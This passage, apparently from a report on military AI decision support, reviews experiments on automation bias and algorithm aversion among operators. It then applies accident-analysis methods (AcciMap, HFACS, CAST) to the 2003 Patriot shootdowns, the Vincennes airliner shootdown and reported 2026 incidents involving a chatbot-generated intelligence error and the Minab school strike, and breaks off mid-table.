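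Such a change could come from how well a person can tell launchers from other objects (sensitivity) or how readily they say "launcher" (the criterion), and signal detection theory measures the two separately. It assumes that each photograph gives the analyst some amount of evidence for a launcher, and that this amount follows one bell curve for photographs with launchers and another, lower on the scale, for those without. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The analyst says "launcher" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off, and the criterion *c* is the distance of that cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks.

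Testers can calculate both from the hit rate *H* (the share of launchers that the analyst calls launchers) and the false alarm rate *F* (the share of other photographs that the analyst calls launchers):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. For this analyst:

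| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 | 0 |
| With the software | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 | −0.51 |

Sensitivity fell slightly, and the negative criterion means that the analyst became more willing to say "launcher", which is why they found more targets. At their unaided sensitivity, they could have found the same 90 launchers alone by lowering their standard, with about 34 false alarms instead of 40.

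When targets are rarer, the software adds more false alarms for each extra target found. If a district has 1,000 vehicles and ten are launchers, the analyst alone would find eight and wrongly flag 198 other vehicles. With the software, the analyst would find nine and wrongly flag 396. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if another team checks every flag before anyone acts on it, but not if each flag leads to a strike.

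The calculation needs many trials. Someone who gets six hits out of six has an infinite *z*, so a short experiment can usually support figures for a group but not for each person in it.

### Random advice in a simulated drone campaign

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission, run first with 135 students and then with 423 American adults online. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence, got a robot's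 opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. It could not process images, and it contradicted participants in half the rounds, regardless of whether they were right. When it disagreed, the students changed their identification 58% of the time and the online group 67%. Both groups reversed their decisions about whether to fire at similar rates. In these rounds, the students' accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, and the online group's from 65% to 41%. The students' accuracy would have stayed at about 72% if they had ignored every objection and dropped to about 28% if they had accepted every one.

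Those who switched may have been acting sensibly. They had been only about 50% confident to begin with, and they could not look at the symbol again. Nobody told them how accurate the robot was or whether their earlier answers had been right. If a person feels they are guessing and assumes that a machine built for the job does better than chance, switching is sensible. The experiments measure how much people trust an unfamiliar machine when they can't check it. Operators who receive a new system without its error rates are in much the same position.

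When the robot agreed with their first answer, participants kept it about 98% of the time and became 16 points more confident, even though its agreement was no evidence that the answer was right. An officer who hears that "the analyst and the AI both think so" might become overconfident for the same reason.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than its projection on a screen. In the online experiment, a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box changed people's minds 65% of the time, compared with 68% for the animated humanoid.

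### Knowing a little about AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an earlier survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then got advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described each adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

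People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them, so it isn't directly comparable with Holbrook's higher figures. If half the advice disagreed with their answers, and they rarely changed an answer when the advice agreed, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched to follow the AI's advice 20% of the time. The figure rose to 25% for those with somewhat more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

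The curve alone cannot establish that, because switching is good when the new answer is right. A further analysis is more convincing. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. However, the participants answered in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, so the level of knowledge at which people trust AI most may have changed since.

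### Cadets who could check for themselves

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same aircraft task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as AI background and practice scores.

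Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians had answered three years earlier. They also got only 52% right in practice, where guessing would get 50%, while the cadets got 77%. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but it can't show how the same civilians would have behaved if they had learned the task properly.

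The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas this description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but "extensively tested" advice was no more likely to be right in the experiment. Relying on such descriptions would help the cadets if the test reports were honest, but would mislead them if a contractor exaggerated.

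Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. They count 229 such rejections by cadets in 516 rounds, or 44%. This count is hard to use because the 516 must include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start, so the cadet had nothing to reject. If 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and got AI advice in four-ninths of them, there were only about 524 easy rounds with advice, including those in which they agreed.

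A rough correction assumes that half the advice was correct and that the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice. In about 199 of the 229 "rejections", the cadets would then have kept an answer that was already right. They would have rejected the AI's help in the other 30 or so, about half of the roughly 59 rounds where they were wrong and the AI was right. If their first answers were right 85% of the time, that share falls to about a quarter. So the cadets probably turned down a good deal of useful advice, but the published totals don't show how much.

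The experiment could detect only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. Errors of omission occur when the software misses a target and the operator, who gets no alert, does nothing. To measure them, a tester would have to hide some real targets from the software and see whether operators found them unprompted.

### Labels that made no difference

An Australian study used a different design and found no automation bias. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked 81 trainee officers to protect a reconnaissance team with a remote-controlled gun. In each of 12 video clips, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon, such as a rifle, or a harmless object, such as a camera, and the trainees had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had a correct label of the kind an AI would add,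 some had a wrong label and some had none.

The labels had no significant effect on whether the first 54 trainees made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label. They darkened and blurred it for the other 27 trainees, but the labels still had no significant effect.

With 27 people, however, each kind of label had only about 54 decisions per set of clips. Chance alone could produce differences of 15 percentage points between groups of that size, so the results from the blurred clips can rule out only a very large effect. The trainees also made only one decision on each clip, with the label already visible, so nobody can calculate their two reliance rates.

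Signal detection reveals something more worrying about the trainees themselves. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimated the chance of a correct decision when a stranger in military clothing, with a wrong label, held a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. Counting a shot at the rifle as a hit and a shot at the camera as a false alarm gives:

| Footage | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *c* |
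|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.07 | −1.00 |
| Blurred | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.28 | −1.00 |

Blurring the clips removed most of the trainees' ability to tell a camera from a rifle, but they were just as ready to shoot. They also felt more confident in their decisions than others who had seen the clear clips.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude instead that the trainees hesitated to fire. They report that, with clear footage, trainees decided correctly 96% of the time when holding fire was right and only 69% of the time when shooting was right. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with the estimates in the table, and fit much better if 96% of the decisions to hold fire and 69% of the shots were correct. On that reading, almost a third of the shots hit someone who posed no threat.

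An article from the Australian Army Research Centre observes that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that personnel will pay attention to it. These trainees may have had little reason to, since they trusted what they could see for themselves. The other experiments also fit quite well with the idea that people rely less on advice they can check. Holbrook's participants had no way to check the robot's advice and followed it most of the time, while the cadets had a guide to the aircraft and seldom followed bad advice. The groups differed in many other ways, so a direct test would give the same people the same advice with and without the means to check it.

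### Refusing the machine

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The largest study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found signs of this. Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision support system used in targeting. They tested their replica on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

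In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias. He argues that legal scholars have so often repeated the worry about people rubber-stamping AI advice that it may become accepted without proof. He adds that this is one study with clear limitations.

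The result is good evidence that these personnel did not defer to the software more than to their colleagues. But comparing the two sources cannot show whether people checked the recommendations from either one. Suppose officers approve 90% of recommendations from human analysts and 80% of those from AI, without reading any of them carefully. The experiment would record aversion to AI, even though officers were approving most AI recommendations without checking them.

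Approval rates also don't measure whether participants decided correctly. If the AI's recommendations were as good as the analysts', the extra refusals meant the force missed legitimate targets, but if the recommendations were worse, the refusals were good judgement. More detailed information removed the gap, but this was an improvement only if participants became more willing to approve sound strikes without also becoming more willing to approve unsound ones.

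Aversion can be dangerous too. An operator who ignores a correct warning that a vehicle is an ambulance makes a worse mistake than one who accepts a few needless warnings. Testers should therefore report the two reliance rates separately for advice to attack and advice to hold back. When advised that they were wrong, Holbrook's participants were less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that bad advice to spare someone may be more persuasive than bad advice to kill.

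### Advice from language models

In most of these experiments, the advice was a single label or recommendation. A language model can answer almost any question, and its fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). There is very little evidence on how serving personnel respond to such advice. The Brazilian Air Force analysts in the pilot by Dantas and colleagues have not yet worked with their assistant, so the pilot has no data on switching.

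In that pilot, Dantas and colleagues ran their models both with a justification of two to four lines for each answer and with only the letter of the chosen option. These outputs could be used in a good experiment. Showing analysts the same wrong answers in both forms could reveal whether the justification itself persuades people.

People may also use language models more for background than for verdicts. Conklin and colleagues cite a long-term study of a working cybersecurity centre, where analysts used a model to make sense of events and rarely let it decide a case. The study's researchers advised that such tools present evidence instead of recommendations.

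A summary has no single answer to accept or reject, but testers can score how an analyst judges each statement in it. Suppose a model summarises ten field reports in 200 statements, and the tester has made 40 of them false. One analyst, who sees the statements without explanations, marks 30 of the false ones and 40 of the true ones as doubtful. Another analyst, who sees an explanation beside each statement, marks 20 false ones and 20 true ones as doubtful.

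The first analyst has a hit rate of 0.75 and a false alarm rate of 0.25, which give a sensitivity of 1.35 and a criterion of 0. The second has rates of 0.50 and 0.125, which give a sensitivity of 1.15 and a criterion of 0.58. If this pattern held across many analysts, the explanations would mainly have made people less suspicious of everything, true or false. The tester would need to save the model's output and show everyone the same text, since a model may word its answer differently each time.

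### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to delay the advice until the operator has reached a judgement, but this is evidently not enough when people can't check their answers. The decide-twice experiments already delay the advice, and Holbrook's participants still gave up most of the answers that conflicted with it.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further, by requiring operators to spend time thinking before the advice appears or by showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures, known as cognitive forcing functions, reduced overtrust. Participants in that experiment were planning healthy meals and did not face a deadline like the six seconds an operator might have before a boat opens fire, so the experiment needs repeating under time pressure.

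Telling operators how uncertain the advice is has produced mixed results. In the nine-country survey, people with little trust in AI hardly reacted to whether the researchers described the AI as fully tested. The West Point cadets reacted strongly to a description that told them nothing about the advice's accuracy. In the 2024 vehicle-planning experiment on transparency, information about the automation's confidence did not bring the benefit that other explanations did.

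Explanations can also increase misplaced trust. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that this could happen when explanations were too simple or too demanding, especially among people who knew little about AI. The review also found that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

The evidence for training people on AI failures is indirect. The cadets learn about AI as part of their course and followed bad advice less often, but they were not randomly assigned to that training. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Letting trainees see the system fail should therefore make them more careful. To confirm this, researchers would have to train one group on the software's known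 failures, give another group the same hours of ordinary practice, and compare the groups' reliance rates a few months later.

The submarine design by Conklin and colleagues uses compulsory reviews as deliberate friction, partly to stop the automation from seeming uniformly reliable. This remedy is untested, and it could fail if crews learn to recognise the compulsory cases and save their attention for those.

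Any of these remedies can look successful simply by making people less willing to change their answers. Suppose a warning that "this software makes mistakes" halves how often the image analyst switches to the software's answer, whether the software is right or wrong. The analyst would correct 8 errors and change 13 right answers to wrong ones, ending with 155 right instead of 150. With better software, which was right in 40 of the 64 disagreements, the same warning would reduce the analyst's net gain from about 11 photographs to about 5. A remedy has improved the analyst's judgement only if switching falls more for wrong advice than for right advice.

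### From volunteers to operators in war

Students and online volunteers have much the same memory and eyesight as soldiers, so experiments with them can show that an effect exists and whether a change to the display makes it stronger or weaker. But the percentages can't be assumed to hold for soldiers. They range from a majority of answers reversed to no measurable effect, depending on the task and the people, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures.

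The stakes in war might make operators more careful, or more willing to accept doubtful advice. The Israeli personnel were most reluctant to follow the software when many civilians could die, even in a simulation. But an operator whose own unit is under fire may fear missing a launcher more than hitting a truck, and would then have a reason to accept doubtful advice. No ethics committee would let researchers reproduce that fear. By comparison, the online volunteers in the drone study earned $4.50, and the cadets earned a bonus of 0.1% of their course marks.

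Fatigue probably makes matters worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people under mental load are especially likely to skip their own checks. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, so neither shows how operators behave ten hours into a night shift. This would be fairly easy to study, since armed forces already run exercises that leave people exhausted. Researchers could give the same operators the same kind of photographs at the start and end of such an exercise.

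An AI agent's rank could affect trust in unexpected ways. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 civilians guided aircraft past enemy fire and could accept, reject or ignore an AI's suggested routes. They trusted the agent more when it had a low rank. However, these civilians were recruited through Facebook and had no military career to protect. For a lieutenant, the rank of the colonel waiting for a target may matter most.

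Orders may affect how operators use AI advice more than any bias does. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the command's decision, not the operator's psychology. An order can have this effect without mentioning trust. If a headquarters requires a written reason for every rejection but none for approvals, and each reason takes two minutes to write, busy operators will approve more strikes whatever they think of the software. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying such effects with whole teams in the laboratory.

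A system that is nearly always right is the hardest condition to reproduce in a test. In the drone and aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about as often as it was right. If a fielded system is wrong once in 50 recommendations, a tester would have to watch one operator handle 1,000 recommendations to see 20 errors. Planting more errors would speed this up, but operators who see an error in every five recommendations will become warier than they would be on duty, so the test will overstate how safe they are. It is better to keep the errors rare and test more people. Fifty operators who each handle 100 recommendations, two of them wrong, would give the tester 100 chances to see whether an operator notices an error.

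## Accident analysis: finding why operators lost control

Real accidents involve danger, exhaustion and pressure from commanders, which laboratory studies of AI advice mostly leave out. They are also rare, so investigators need to learn as much as they can from each one. But many inquiries end once investigators find a person who made a mistake.

### Why "human error" is a poor place to stop

In August 2009, a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes giving the order as platoon leader. The platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos immediately took responsibility.

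But another leader with the same three reports would probably have given the same order. An investigator could learn more by checking whether the reports were independent. If each source is wrong 10% of the time, three independent sources will all be wrong 1 time in 1,000. If the snipers saw an enemy because the intercepts had led them to expect one, and the snipers then influenced the machine gunners, the figure could be close to 1 in 10.

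In his field guide for investigators, Dekker treats human error as the start of an inquiry. People usually do what makes sense to them at the time, so the investigator has to find out why a fatal action made sense. With military AI, it is especially tempting to stop at human error, because if every strike needs a person's approval, an inquiry will always find a human decision shortly before the accident.

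### Three ways to look further

AcciMap, which the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, is a one-page diagram of how distant decisions affected the operator. The analyst starts with inquiry reports, interviews and documents, including some from levels of authority well above the operator. They draw about six levels, with government at the top, followed by regulators, senior management, local management, people's actions, and equipment and surroundings. They place each contributing decision or event on its level and draw arrows from causes to effects. They test each arrow by asking whether the effect would probably have happened without the cause.

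Shappell and Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for US Navy and Marine Corps aviation. The analyst usually sorts the findings of a completed investigation into 19 categories on four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made those acts more likely, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Because the categories are fixed, analysts can count findings across many accidents. They might learn, for example, that poor supervision contributed to 30 of 50 drone crashes and fatigue to only five.

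CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the inquiry method for STAMP, the accident model behind STPA. Analysts use it after a loss has happened, in five steps:

1. Define the loss and the hazard that led to it, and set out the events without assigning blame.
2. Draw the control structure that was supposed to prevent the loss, with its commands and feedback.
3. For each controller, work out what it did, what it took to be true and why that seemed reasonable.
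4. Look for weaknesses that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication or changes that nobody reviewed.
5. Recommend changes, and say who should check that they work.

The analysis produces a list of missing or ineffective controls and feedback, with an explanation of each. *Systems Human Factors and Ergonomics Methods* (Jackson, Read and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers have applied methods such as AcciMap and STAMP.

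### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a crew in Kuwait operating Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base, killing both airmen. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, which appeared to be coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query and got no answer, so they fired.

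According to the British Board of Inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. They could do little in that time to test what the screen told them:

- They could query the aircraft's encrypted IFF, but the Tornado's equipment did not answer. The Board thought a power fault was the likely cause, and the airmen may have had no warning of it.
- They could not use a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, because the battery did not have the codes loaded.
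- They could not see the wider air picture, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery.
- They could wait. The Board believed that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the crew's training was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

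On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that the Americans had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), drawing on the Army psychologist John Hawley, describes how the battery came to fire. Its launchers were on standby, so they could not fire. When a missile track appeared, the battalion told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", which the people involved took to mean "prepare". But the system was in automatic mode, and it fired once the launchers were ready.

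In 2005, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It found that IFF had performed poorly and that the air-defence systems shared too little information. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war its crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

### An AcciMap of the Tornado shootdown

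An analyst working from the two official reports might fill in the levels like this:

| Level | What happened there | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement and design | Designers made Patriot largely automatic and gave it broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world | The software could classify a descending jet as a missile |
| Army doctrine and training | Instructors taught crews to fire early and trust the system, and concentrated on generic threats rather than false alarms | The crew did not wait for the track to change |
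| Theatre command | The rules allowed a battery to fire in self-defence at anything classified as an anti-radiation missile | The classification was enough to justify firing |
| Battalion | The battery began operating without its own communications equipment or the codes for the second IFF mode | The crew had no wider picture and only one way to query the aircraft |
| Crew | They queried the aircraft, got no answer and fired | The missile hit the Tornado |
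| Equipment and surroundings | The Tornado's IFF was silent, and its descent fitted the criteria | The false symbol appeared, and the query failed |

The arrows from the bottom row lead back up to the crew. The silent IFF helped to produce the symbol and then gave the crew no sign that it was wrong. Arrows from several other factors also lead to the crew's decision, and removing any one of those factors might have saved the aircraft. The Board thought, for example, that a better view of the wider operation would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

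HFACS would include many of the same factors, with the missing equipment under resource management and the training under supervision or organisational process. But its first level covers unsafe acts, and it is debatable whether the crew committed one, since they followed their rules and training. An analyst who records a "decision error" has already partly accepted operator error as the explanation, although the method is meant to look beyond it.

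### What STAMP adds

A CAST analyst would also ask what each controller took to be true and what information could have corrected it:

| Controller | Its picture of the situation | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew | A missile is about to hit our radar | Friendly air traffic nearby, and how often this symbol is wrong |
| Patriot software | A fast, descending object that does not answer IFF is a missile | Which aircraft were due to land |
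| Tornado crew | Our IFF is answering | A cockpit warning when it stopped |
| Senior commanders | IFF and the rules of engagement will protect our aircraft | How often batteries misclassified friendly aircraft |

Patriot's software used the lack of an IFF reply when it classified the Tornado as a missile. The crew then checked the classification with another IFF query, which depended on the same faulty equipment, so the human check was weaker than it appeared.

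A rough calculation shows how much an independent check can matter. Suppose IFF fails on 1% of 41,000 flights, and one in 1,000 of the aircraft with failed IFF flies like a missile. The software would misclassify 0.41 aircraft on average. If the crew had an independent check that caught 90% of these errors, they would shoot down an average of 0.041 aircraft. If their only check were another IFF query, which would fail again, the average would stay at 0.41.

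CAST also suits the F/A-18 case, where Scharre's account suggests that nobody at the battery intended to fire at that moment. The command "ready" was safe in one mode and lethal in another. An AcciMap could show an arrow from the order to the launch, but an analyst drawing the control structure for CAST has to work out what the command does in each mode. Telling crews to be more careful would not change what the command does, so the remedy would be to make the mode obvious to whoever gives the order, or to require a separate command to fire.

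An analyst filling in the top row of the AcciMap or the bottom row of the CAST table would also ask what senior people had already learned. Hawley has written that prewar tests revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, and that the Army had not resolved it. If he is right, the feedback existed, but the people who could change the system did not act on it.

### USS Vincennes, where the data were right

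On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing at about 380 knots, but crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

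Training crews to distrust automation would have addressed the Patriot accident, where the crew needed reasons to doubt their screen. The same training could have made the Vincennes accident more likely, because that crew needed to read their screen more accurately.

The analysis also needs to explain why the crew misread the screen. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so someone had to read it as a number on a smaller screen and compare it with earlier numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The investigators also thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew interpreted the data. A display of the aircraft's recent altitudes might have helped the crew more than a general warning about expectations.

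### A false report about a Chinese ship

A near miss that CNN reported from the 2026 war with Iran resembles the Patriot case more than the Vincennes case. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had entered information about the ship's manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.

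The analyst used AI again to put this conclusion into the military's standard report format, then sent the report out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Officials did not examine the report more closely until just before the operation, when they found the error and called off the boarding.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the report look like a conventional intelligence product. In CAST terms, the format had served as feedback. A properly laid-out report used to suggest that an analyst had worked through the evidence, because writing one took knowledge and time. The format is no longer evidence of that work when software can produce it in seconds, but readers may keep trusting it.

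An AcciMap would also include two higher-level conditions from Schuler's article. The Pentagon was pushing to become an "AI-first" force, and its organisations had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Both are plausible causes, but neither arrow passes the test yet. An investigator would have to find out whether this analyst was under pressure to work faster, and whether they would have followed a verification standard if there had been one.

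CNN based its story on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that outsiders do not know exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion or how the error was discovered.

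Keating nevertheless considers the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but laboratory researchers can identify this bias by recording what people think before they see the advice, and nobody has published what this analyst thought beforehand. The analyst may have ignored good reason to doubt the chatbot, or may not have known enough about the cargo to notice anything wrong. The first explanation would suggest changing training or workload, and the second would suggest giving the job to someone who knows nuclear equipment.

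Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. But she thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data come from. An inquiry could test this by comparing the report with earlier false reports that analysts wrote without AI, and checking how far each got before somebody caught it.

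### What is known about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war, a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and AI's role was still unresolved.

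The press accounts agree most about the data. Military Times relays a CNN report that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of US press reports, adds that American analysts had noticed the site's change of use in 2019 and recorded it in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database.

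The accounts of AI's role are harder to reconcile. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Palantir's decision support software, the Maven Smart System, to identify priority targets in the campaign. In March, however, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human one. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports much the same from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign.

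By September, US media were reporting that Pentagon investigators had found that overreliance on AI was one of the causes. According to CCTV's summary, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

These accounts may both be right. People failed to update a database, a kind of error that predates AI, and others then failed to check it because they thought the software would. If the September reports are accurate, a CAST analyst would record that some staff at Minab relied on a check that didn't exist. This differs from the Patriot case, where the crew's IFF query was a real check that failed.

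David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision to strike. Even if he is right, that leaves open what the person could see and whether they had time to look further. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, but planners may have prepared many of them long before the war. The rate is therefore not evidence of how much time anyone spent on the school.

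Palantir has since upgraded Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before it makes recommendations, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. That could catch some such errors, but it probably would not have found the 2019 note unless the upgrade also connected Maven to the system that held it.

### Where accident analysis goes wrong

Investigators know the outcome, which makes some clues look more obvious than they were at the time. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the Minab site. Suppose analysts were reviewing 5,000 old military sites, of which 50 had become civilian, and bright walls were visible at 40 of those 50 and at 400 of the other 4,950. A site with bright walls would then have a 9% chance of being civilian (40 out of 440). That is a strong reason to look again before bombing the site, but the walls would not have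 seemed like proof that it was civilian.

Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by giving the original analyst's file to other analysts who do not know the outcome, mixed in with similar files from cases that ended well. If most of these analysts also approve the target, replacing the original analyst is unlikely to help. This method works better for reviewing images and documents than for recreating a one-minute decision by people who think a missile is about to hit them.

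Analysts also disagree. Olsen and Shorrock tested a version of HFACS with Australian Defence Force air traffic controllers in 2010 and found that it was not reliable enough, because people often put the same finding in different categories. Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two analysts sort 40 findings and choose the same level for 26 of them, or 65%. If each puts half of the findings under unsafe acts, 20% on each of the next two levels and 10% on the last, they would agree 34% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

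$$\kappa = \frac{0.65 - 0.34}{1 - 0.34} \approx 0.47$$

This is usually considered only moderate agreement. Two AcciMaps of the same accident may differ even more, because AcciMap has no standard list of causes. One analyst might stop at the battalion that lacked communications equipment, while another traces the shortage to a budget decision. Salmon and two colleagues applied AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to a fatal school trip in New Zealand. They found that the fixed categories of HFACS suited comparisons across many accidents, while AcciMap and STAMP covered more of the wider system. A sensible compromise is to draw AcciMaps of individual accidents first, then agree on categories for counting the causes they share.

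Systems methods can reveal people whom an ordinary inquiry would miss, such as whoever sent the Patriot battery into action without its communications equipment. Some critics object that these methods spread blame so widely that nobody is accountable, which is a serious concern after a strike on a school. Courts and commanders still have to decide who was culpable. They should do this separately from the accident analysis, because witnesses who expect punishment will be less willing to describe what they misunderstood.

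Because of secrecy, outsiders can study only the parts of an accident that somebody has published or leaked. Soon after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had a role. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026). An earlier archive suggests how much can stay hidden. The New York Times obtained the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the air war in the Middle East since 2014, and found deeply flawed intelligence and rushed targeting.

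It also leaves researchers with few cases where they can be sure AI was involved. The first public US statement that machine learning had supported particular strikes came only in February 2024, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. The cases that become public are probably unusual, because journalists are more likely to hear about a dead child or an aborted raid than about a wrong label that an operator corrected.

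Even complete records would leave much uncertainty when accidents are rare. If a system completes 300 engagements without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, because a system with that rate would complete 300 engagements without an error about 5% of the time. Near misses would provide much more evidence, but only if people record them. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, an incident the public knows about only because people talked to CNN. That near miss gave the officials an excellent opportunity to learn how a false report gets through and how somebody catches one.

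### What a military reporting system would need to collect

Public databases cannot fill this gap. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* covers the Minab strike, but it is compiled from press reports and has to qualify almost everything with "reportedly". In September 2026, three US senators asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to both the Minab and the Chinese ship cases, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). That might explain those two incidents. To find patterns, armed forces would need to collect the same information about every error and near miss:

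| What to record | Why analysts need it | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
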